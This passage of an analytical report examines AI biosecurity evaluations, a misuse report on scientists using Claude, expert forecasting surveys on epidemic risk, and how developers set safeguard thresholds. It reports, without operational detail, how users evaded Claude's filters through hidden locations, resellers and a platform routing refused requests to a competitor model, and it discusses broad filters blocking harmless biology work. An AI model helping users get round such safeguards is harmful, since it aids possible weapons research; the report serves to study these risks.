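Sonnet had reached the second stage. A model at that stage adds little danger by itself, since the person guiding it already knows about the threat, but it is a sign to the developer that a later model may reveal the threat to others. The sign may not come in time, because a model could skip a stage.

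The experiment illustrates the method but is weaker evidence that the stages exist. It involved only two people, too few for a control group, and Esvelt may have given hints unintentionally. Sonnet also chose the passages to be marked, which might have favoured its own style of answer. The test works only once because later models can access the published report.

Esvelt suggested that developers invite leading biologists with private concerns to test future models in secure settings certified by a trusted third party. Few such biologists would have time to examine every release, so he also proposed an automated version. One model would explore many possible conversations. A biologist would train a second model to recognise a particular secret threat and search the transcripts for it. The second model would contain the secret, so it would need to be protected as strictly as the biologist's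 own notes.

A private-threat test would have helped in evaluating Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic does not mention one in its account of the evaluations. Anthropic found that the model gave weak answers to weak questions and that the fellows needed expertise to get useful ones, which resembles Esvelt's second stage. But without a known answer to look for, the experts could not tell whether the model had missed something important or there was nothing to find.

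### Scientists who used Claude

Evaluations show what a model can do for experts, but not whether experts with worrying projects are using one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some evidence from its own customers. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes five cases involving working scientists:

| Research | Claude's part | What complicates the case |
|---|---|---|
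| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | A filter blocked help with a grant application; Claude later edited research documents | Civilian researchers planned the work at a military institute |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | The work could also help to spot a natural pandemic strain early |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | The proposal aimed to weaken the virus |
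| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Helped to build both | The stated aim was new medicines |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with research and progress reports | The researcher framed the work as medical but asked for vague descriptions of the agents |

The cases are good evidence that some scientists in state-supported programmes will go to considerable trouble to use American models. They hid their locations, bought access through resellers and, in the chikungunya case, used a platform that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to that platform in May, but its operator returned within days.

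The five cases provide much less evidence about how much Claude helped. None involved a Fable or Mythos model. In the bird flu case, filters limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company estimated that the help was limited and mostly clerical. The grant application shows that Claude can save a scientist time, but it is weak evidence that Claude can help produce laboratory results. Anthropic could not compare any of these scientists with colleagues who worked without AI.

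The cases are also unrepresentative, because Anthropic chose notable examples. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It presented the cases as evidence of dual-use research and evasion, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

The outside reviewers drew stronger conclusions. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, described the scientists as state-sponsored weapons developers. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told The New York Times that the report supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence,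 said the company did not know whether anyone in the chikungunya case meant to turn the research into a weapon.

Klein's position fits the published evidence better. Weber's suspicion is reasonable, given a US intelligence assessment, cited by Anthropic, that several states probably maintain offensive weapons programmes, but the assessment does not show that these five projects belonged to such a programme. An innocent explanation from the scientists would be only weak reassurance, because they might be mistaken about the purpose of their own work. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A company reading chat logs may therefore never find out what a project is for.

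Claude's filters let through most of the work in the toxin cases by design, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic impact. A filter broad enough to stop experts from designing new toxins would also stop them from designing new drugs. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it had checked.

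Weber also wants companies to limit such capabilities to trusted researchers, and Anthropic has taken that approach with its newest model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the model, because its skill in biology could be used for good or harm. Vetting means judging the user instead of each request, and this is easier when the user is a scientist who works openly at a known institution. It will be harder with customers of resellers like the one in the orthopoxvirus case, where a single account served more than a dozen unrelated people.

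## Surveys and forecasts of how far experts disagree

When experts rate a model after working with it, as Anthropic's panel did with Mythos 5.1, they may disagree partly because they gave it different problems. Forecasting surveys make disagreement easier to measure because everyone estimates the probability of the same event.

### The July 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict serious risks, has run two such surveys on AI and biology. In the earlier one, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

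The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* drew on 46 experts, including faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, think tank researchers, and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Only about eight were laboratory biologists with no biosecurity background. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity probably take the danger more seriously than the average biologist does, so the panel may lean towards concern.

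The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, or roughly one such epidemic every 330 years. The Institute then described 13 capabilities that AI models might have by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. For a model that matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median rose to 1.5%. Some other capabilities raised it by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' answers were much like the experts'.

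Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. SecureBio and the Institute then tested this and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched it by April 2025. Comparing o3 with teams partly answers the objection that a lone virologist is a weak comparison, though there were only five teams.

The forecasters' mistake about timing also affects their 0.3% figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if the capability arrives early, must think early arrival is no more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. The forecasters therefore thought models would probably improve slowly. Once o3 had matched the top team, their answers implied a current risk nearer 1.5%.

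That rise did not appear in the Institute's next survey, which it ran after Active Site approached it in August 2025. The median was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panel was different, and some members may not have known about o3's score. Others may have decided, once a model had passed the test, that passing was less alarming than they had expected. Either way, what experts say they would think of a result is an unreliable guide to what they will think once they see it.

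The July survey also covered safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus. With two sets of measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the added risk. One set required frontier models to remain proprietary and have protections against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. The other legally required DNA synthesis companies in major economies to screen their customers and orders. The forecast therefore offers little reassurance where people can download a model of similar ability and remove its protections.

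### From probabilities to expected deaths

The survey's results imply a minimum number of additional deaths. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points, and the epidemic kills at least 100,000 people by definition:

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 additional expected deaths a year

This calculation treats the two medians as if they were one person's probabilities and counts at most one epidemic a year. It also uses the smallest epidemic that qualifies, so 1,200 deaths is a minimum. Not all of those deaths can be attributed to a model's skill at virology questions. If a model matches the top team so early, AI has probably advanced quickly in other ways too, and forecasters may have had those advances in mind.

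Righetti (2025) gives a larger estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considering only individuals and very small groups trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplied estimates of how many people have the means and the intent, how many would succeed technically, how many would avoid being stopped, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti then supposed that AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that it also helped them write attack plans that judges called "satisfactory" on a scale like RAND's, a rating no team reached in 2023. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which Righetti equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

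The two probabilities rise by broadly similar amounts, so most of the tenfold difference in deaths comes from the assumed size of the epidemic. Righetti's totals imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that size, the rise in probability in the Institute's survey would mean about 17,000 additional deaths a year instead of 1,200.

These figures are imprecise. Righetti's 90% range for the probability with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, and its lower end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. They had seen Righetti's analysis, so their similar answers support it less than independent estimates would have.

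### What forecasters expected from the laboratory trial

Forecasts about Active Site's trial of novices could be checked within months. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 77 people predicted the share of participants who would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI models |
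|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected the models to help, and the virologists overestimated the novices most.

The virologists' main error was to overestimate how many beginners would succeed without a model, by a factor of more than four. They may have had their own students in mind, who have supervisors to ask. This error counts somewhat against Donoughe's view that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into words, since the virologists underestimated how hard beginners would find the work. They expected less from the models than the superforecasters did, predicting that the success rate would rise by one-third rather than double.

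The differences between the groups could be partly due to chance. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the forecasts with models and 0.18 for those without. Comparing superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.24 and 0.73. When they bootstrapped the sample, redrawing it at random many times, the three groups kept the same order in just over 75% of the draws. They call the order robust, but the usual standard would require it to hold much more often.

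Superforecasters are not always more accurate than domain experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts, including on 38 near-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. These questions are a better test of general skill than one trial, though they covered subjects as far from virology as climate change and nuclear war.

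Forecasters in the two biology surveys erred in opposite directions. They expected models to match a team of virologists on a written test about five years later than they did, and they expected novices using models to do several times better at lab work than they actually did.

### Agreement on evidence or movement towards the group

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Before anyone saw the trial results, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. At those yearly rates, such an outbreak would happen on average once in 20,000 years or once in a century.

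Different views about novices' laboratory skill explain little of this disagreement. The 15 people who most accurately forecast the trial's results gave a median answer of 0.18%, but the middle half of their answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. They must have disagreed about other things, such as how many people would attempt an attack or whether an outbreak would spread. Accidents may also explain some of the disagreement, since the question covered laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases. A respondent worried about leaks could give a high figure without thinking AI matters much.

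Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least as lopsided as 26 to nine would happen about 0.6% of the time, so the downward movement was probably real. But it was small. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and a footnote indicates that counting all 77 people instead of only these 65 can make as large a difference.

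The middle half of the forecasts also fell within a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing both the trial results and each other's forecasts brought respondents closer to agreement. Since respondents saw both, the survey can't show how much each contributed.

The trial results are a good explanation for the lower median, because the models had helped less than most people expected. Hypothetical laboratory results had also changed respondents' forecasts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% when they supposed that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without.

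The results explain the narrowing less well. If everyone had cut their estimate by a third, the middle half would have run from 0.0033% to 0.67%, still a 200-fold range. For that ratio to shrink, the high forecasts had to fall by a larger proportion than the low ones, or the low ones had to rise. Someone at 0.005% had no obvious reason to go up after a disappointing result for the models, but did have one after seeing that most other people had said 0.1% or more.

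The 15 most accurate forecasters had the least to learn from the trial's results, yet six of them lowered their estimates, the same share as in the whole group (40%), and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Fifteen people are too few to show why, but these changes fit forecasters moving towards the group's estimates at least as well as they fit surprise at the trial.

Moving towards other people's forecasts can be sensible. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.005% and 0.05%, and a well-informed colleague's estimate is some evidence, though weaker if the colleague has read the same papers and attended the same workshops. So the narrower range is better evidence that the respondents had seen each other's forecasts than that they had resolved their disagreement. The Institute could separate the two effects by randomly assigning half of a panel to see only the trial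 results and the other half to see the results and everyone's forecasts.

Respondents came to agree even more closely about the result of a repeat trial. Their median forecast for the model group in 2026 was a 7% success rate, and half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only five successes would fall in that range, and even if the true rate were exactly 7%, that number would occur only about 18% of the time. Respondents expected the rate to rise slowly after that, to 11% in 2030. These forecasts may prove too low, because the July panel had underestimated the pace of progress on the virology test by about five years, and newer models avoid some of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025.

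### Medians, small panels and shared authors

The median is a poor summary of such scattered answers for anyone planning for a disaster, because expected deaths depend on the average. If everyone in the top quarter had said 10% instead of 1%, the median would still have been 0.3%, but the average would have been at least 2.6%. However, one careless answer of 50% would dominate the average, so readers need the whole distribution as well as either figure.

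The medians are uncertain because the groups are small. With 17 virologists, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest, which covers nine of the 17 answers.

People who built the tests also helped to write the July survey. Williams's co-authors include Seth Donoughe and Emily Soice of SecureBio, and Righetti was later a senior author of the Active Site trial. Their knowledge was useful for describing each capability precisely enough to forecast. But helping to write the survey also gave them a say in which capabilities the panel considered, and asking what would happen if models passed a given test encourages people to treat that test as important. The Institute's summaries do not name the forecasters, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them had written or answered questions for the test.

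The field is small, so some overlap among the experts consulted is likely. Righetti thanks Casagrande, Sandbrink, Esvelt, Pannu, Brent and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley for discussions and interviews, and together they represent most sides of the argument about novices. They do not necessarily endorse the estimates, but their help shows how often the same few dozen people inform work that readers might take as independent.

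A different panel answering a different question can give a far higher estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey repeated in rounds, usually with participants seeing the group's answers between rounds. Its 272 AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 above 10%, even with practical safeguards. By comparison, an annual risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years. However, the Delphi category included cyberattacks as well as biological, chemical, nuclear and other weapons, and $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe without any deaths. The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered a chance above 10% if nothing changed, so many of them may have tended to give high estimates.

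The Forecasting Research Institute now collects forecasts from AI models as well. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September that combines forecasts from four leading models, including forecasts of harm from human-caused epidemics. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the Institute's own benchmark in July, and models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. The four models' estimates of the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI before 2051 still ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with 2% from a human panel. The models' forecasts are also not independent, because the models were trained on much the same text, which probably includes the human surveys.

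### Whether developers use the forecasts

No developer is known to have cited either biology survey as the basis for a capability threshold. OpenAI's current thresholds, which date from April 2025, and those Anthropic used that year were written too early to be based on the surveys. Anthropic has mentioned expert forecasters, and Google DeepMind has mentioned expert surveys, but neither company identified them. Both companies rewrote their thresholds in 2026, and the Institute's surveys could have influenced those changes, though neither has said so.

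The thresholds, as worded, mostly don't depend on such forecasts anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic define theirs by what a model would enable someone to do and how bad the result could be, not by how likely anyone is to try. Google DeepMind's critical level is an exception because it refers to additional expected harm, which can't be calculated without a probability. A 200-fold disagreement about that probability would make it hard to say when a model had reached that level.

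Righetti did connect a forecast to a company's threshold, arguing that the 12,000 additional deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion, would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But this compares an average over many years, most of which would have no epidemic, with a definition that describes the damage when something goes wrong. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would meet that definition whether its annual probability was 1% or 0.005%.

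## How developers decided when experts disagreed

A company must decide before release whether its next model needs a filter on biology questions, but it cannot base that decision on forecasts that differ 200-fold. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about four such decisions to show who made them and what outside specialists had found by then. Anthropic's decisions go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who administers its safety framework.

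| Model | Finding on the threshold | Response | Who decided | Disagreement made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Not reached | Kept existing safeguards | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Experts' mixed conclusions, in summary |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Undetermined | Added stronger safeguards | The same two officials, under Anthropic's policy | None in detail |
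| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence | Treated the model as High | OpenAI's leaders, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Experts' doubts about help to novices |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | CB-1 treated as met, CB-2 not met | Added filters aimed at both | Responsible Scaling Officer | Evidence on both sides of CB-2 |

### Mixed findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic built some disagreement into its process. One internal team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and wrote a report, another wrote a critique of it, and both documents went to the two officials. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the teams repeated this several times because the early results were complicated. Anthropic also consulted outside experts about the final results.

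Deloitte's specialists spent three days with the model and then assessed whether releasing it without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They found that it was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor but still made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. Anthropic took these findings as evidence that the model did not need stronger safeguards.

The wider red teaming gave less clear results. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that some experts saw improvement in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures to succeed. Most experts thought tacit knowledge was important, but some suspected that people overstated how much of a barrier it was.

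Anthropic also ran two planning trials, which Deloitte graded. Recruited participants averaged 24% with the internet alone and 50% with the model, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. Both groups did about 2.1 times as well with the model. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that a 2.8-fold improvement or less was acceptable and that a fivefold improvement or more would add significant risk. Neither group could have improved fivefold, because five times even the lower baseline of 24% is 120%. The 2.8-fold threshold was more useful, because the recruited participants would have reached it with an average of 67%.

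Other tests were harder to interpret. The model scored 69.7% on a 13-part virology task, where Anthropic would rule out danger if the score was below 50% and assume danger if it was above 80%. The model outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's limit of 27. It had already scored above the human baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test.

Anthropic concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. An important reason was that nobody in the trials had produced a convincing plan without critical failures, although one employee scored 91%. Anthropic's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the planning results. But it also saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, so the margin cannot have been very wide.

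### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if the company had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted to have them ready before they became necessary and to start improving them early.

Testing then gave Anthropic more reason to act. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside red teamers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic did not give it the new protections.

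Anthropic still had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Jared Kaplan told TIME, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." The company's policy did not require it to know. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* says a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below one.

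This rule of caution changes which side has to prove its case. Suppose two experts think a model would help novices build a weapon, two think it would not, and no test can settle the question before release. A company that requires proof of danger would release the model without new restrictions, while one that requires proof of safety would add them, and neither would have to decide which experts are right.

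Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold. Instead, the cautious treatment became its normal practice. By June 2026, Anthropic was prepared to classify a strong new model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", partly because it had not ruled out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

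OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on June 18, 2025, predicted that upcoming models would reach the High capability level in biology. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" to o3.

OpenAI said it had consulted specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism on its threat model and tests. It conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, but thought it unacceptable to wait for an incident before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

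A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to High and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

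ChatGPT agent improved only slightly on earlier models in most of OpenAI's own tests. It scored no higher than they did on virology troubleshooting. It did best on questions about faulty laboratory protocols but still scored below the median expert. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, also judged the agent's performance similar to that of models like o3.

SecureBio found a larger difference on tasks that required searching through many sources. On ten difficult biology questions, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured ChatGPT agent in the comparison. But SecureBio's two virologists found that ChatGPT agent could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one conversation.

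OpenAI asked seven other experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. The experts saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months.

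Those findings did not settle whether the model had reached the High threshold, which concerns novices. The experts expected people with some training to benefit most but thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI reported no trial of ChatGPT agent with novices. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic, among seven companies, with a human uplift trial. OpenAI's 2024 study had used GPT-4.

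While developing the threat model, the outside experts raised the additional concern that AI could help experts working with known threats. OpenAI responded with safeguards before launch. Its framework has no threshold for that kind of help, so these safeguards went beyond its written policy.

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, defended the company's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), he argued that release without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI soon made the same decision for gpt-5-thinking, according to its *GPT-5 system card*.

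### Two thresholds for Claude Mythos 5

By June 2026, the decision about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, had become harder than the one about CB-1, which concerns novices. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it admitted that it could not say so with full confidence.

The strongest evidence that it had came from a crop protection exercise, an earlier version of the one Anthropic later used for Mythos 5.1. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still take the top two places one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the generalists had an advantage, but it does suggest that any advantage the specialists had was small. Graders estimated that the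 plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, compared with 16 hours in the exercise.

Deloitte's panel thought Mythos 5 was better overall than Mythos Preview, the previous leading model. Several outside and internal experts said it had done work they would otherwise have given to a specialist consultant. In a separate trial, however, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also found that the model rarely proposed anything new and sometimes continued with a plan after detecting flaws in it.

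Anthropic gave most weight to those weaknesses. It also discounted strong test results in general because, in its experience, models do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks. It placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but "near the border". Even so, it thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of making a novel weapon.

Anthropic therefore released the model to the public as Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to those abilities through Mythos 5. But it did not take every measure it associates with CB-2. It kept its existing security, and it thought a determined attempt by a sophisticated state would have a significant chance of obtaining an unprotected copy, for example by stealing the model's weights. If Anthropic had found that the model met CB-2, its own recommendations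 for the industry would have called for much stronger protection against theft.

### What settled the disagreements

New evidence partly explains when developers strengthened safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards than Sonnet 4 after tests and red teamers found a real difference between the two models. Evidence explains less about OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High, because the agent's results were close to those of o3, which OpenAI had kept below High.

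The rule of caution better explains the decisions on ChatGPT agent and Opus 4, and the CB-1 decision on Mythos 5. In each case the company acted on a risk it could not confirm. But Anthropic did not apply the rule consistently. It assumed that Mythos 5 had crossed the CB-1 threshold because it was uncertain, yet concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, although it was uncertain about that too. If the 2025 rule had still applied, Anthropic could hardly have counted a model "near the border" as sufficiently far below the threshold.

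Rewording matters most for CB-2. Anthropic dropped the wording about significant help only weeks before it judged Mythos 5, and that wording came close to describing the model. No public evidence shows that Anthropic made the change to get a particular result, but it made it easier to acknowledge that the model helped experts while finding CB-2 unmet.

Critics had raised a related complaint when Opus 4 came out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Anthropic activated the third without publicly defining the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In May 2025, the month Opus 4 launched, Anthropic also narrowed its third-level security standard, which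 no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. These changes affected what the safeguards had to achieve, but they don't explain why Anthropic applied them to Opus 4, because the threshold for help to novices had stayed much the same.

Company officials always had to judge how much weight each piece of evidence deserved. Their judgement mattered most where the tests and rules allowed either answer, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's middling virology score and the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5. Caution therefore best explains how the companies handled doubts about novices, while judgement, helped by the new wording, best explains how Anthropic handled CB-2. In both cases, the companies could decide without the experts agreeing.

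### The cost of caution and the Fable 5 filters

The main argument for caution is that the two possible mistakes are so different. A company can loosen an unnecessary filter within weeks, but nobody can undo an epidemic. A safeguard is worth having if

reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe × damage from the catastrophe > yearly cost of the safeguard

Suppose a filter costs its users $500 million a year in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The filter's benefits match or exceed its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. An expert who puts the total risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.005% would reject the filter, since even removing the whole risk would not be enough. An expert who puts it at 1% would accept a filter that removed a tenth of the risk. Both figures lie within the range of specialists'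 forecasts, so the calculation clarifies their disagreement but does not resolve it.

The safeguards mostly burden people who are not trying to make weapons. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's monitor on deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of the responses it flagged were acceptable. It also missed 16% of those it should have caught. OpenAI had chosen to catch more dangerous material even though this meant blocking some safe uses. The monitor was only one of several protections. Still, Heidecke had told Axios that even 99% accuracy would not be enough and that such systems needed "near perfection".

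Fable 5 showed how far a company might go in that direction. At launch, its filters sent almost every biology question to an older Claude model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task because of harmless requests.

Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration and accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. It also said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the filter. The broad filter was therefore both a precaution and a way to release Fable 5 sooner. People who used the model for other subjects benefited from the earlier release, while the filter's restrictions fell mostly on those who wanted help with biology.

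In August 2026, after asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the filter and retrained the filter. Diverted requests fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the new filter catches everything dangerous that the old one did, at least that share of the earlier diversions was unnecessary. Anthropic said it had checked that the filter still "generally" responded to harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how often the filter missed such requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change added any risk.

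The remaining restrictions cover virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic vets professional biologists and gives them more permissive access. That addresses much of the complaint from established laboratories, but it will help less for students and small companies that cannot easily prove their credentials. Diverted requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The diversion therefore makes most sense as a barrier to advanced work, where the gap between the two models matters most.

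### Warning levels and triggers agreed in advance

The Mythos 5 decision has prompted calls for levels between "not crossed" and "crossed". Thresholds such as CB-2 cover the whole route from design to deployment, which no company can ethically test. Evaluators need evidence about the entire route to show that a model has crossed such a threshold, but they can argue that it has not by finding just one step where it still falls short. Incomplete evidence therefore favours a finding of "not crossed", even when everyone acts in good faith.

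One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels for individual obstacles. A company would commit in advance to apply particular safeguards if, for example, a model cut the time a task took by a set amount or needed much less correction from experts. Anthropic already did something similar on a small scale by requiring further evaluation when a model scored between 50% and 80% on its virology task. Google DeepMind's "tracked" level also covers cases below its critical threshold, though it depends on the size of the harm rather than on which obstacles a model removes.

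The crop exercise shows how such a trigger might work. A trigger set at a tenfold saving of expert time would have applied to Mythos 5, if the graders' estimates were right. But nobody did the same task without AI, so the saving was a guess. Before relying on that trigger, a company would need a proper comparison group and would have to show that time saved on crop protection is relevant to weapons work.

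Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, wants each trigger tied to an action. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. He advised against alerting the president at once because the team had agreed beforehand to look for sustained spread between people, and nearby emergency rooms had seen no unusual rise in cases. The agreed signal protected the team from both overreacting and missing a real emergency.

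For AI, Panjabi would watch for three developments:

- someone without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement;
- an order to a DNA supplier, or a run in an automated laboratory, that uses a worrying sequence designed by AI;
- proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires.

Experts could disagree about whether any of these triggers had been met. In the Active Site trial, for example, models seemed to help novices with cell culture, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without them. Experts could differ on whether that result met the first trigger. The triggers would need numerical thresholds and an agreed test.

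Some of the actions that Panjabi pairs with signals are also needed to detect those signals. For example, Panjabi recommends tracing tools as a response to an order for an AI-designed sequence, but officials cannot spot such an order without them, so governments would have to build the tools before any signal appeared. Panjabi also wants independent evaluators to test models before release, and criticises a voluntary accord that President Trump and AI companies signed in October 2026 because it leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

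### Who pays the experts and who sees their work

Developers pay for much of the advice they receive, and a few organisations supply a large share of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Deloitte graded the planning trials, carried out red teaming, and helped build the long virology task and collect expert scores for another test. For ChatGPT agent, SecureBio supplied virology questions and assessed the model, and its experts helped review the threat model.

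This overlap can matter even if payment doesn't influence anyone. If one firm's specialists misjudge which step is hardest for an attacker, the mistake can affect the trial grades, the red-team report and the design of a test. The AI developer may then see three results that seem to support each other but share the same error. Using different specialists for each role would reduce this risk, though the field is small and many specialists know each other's work.

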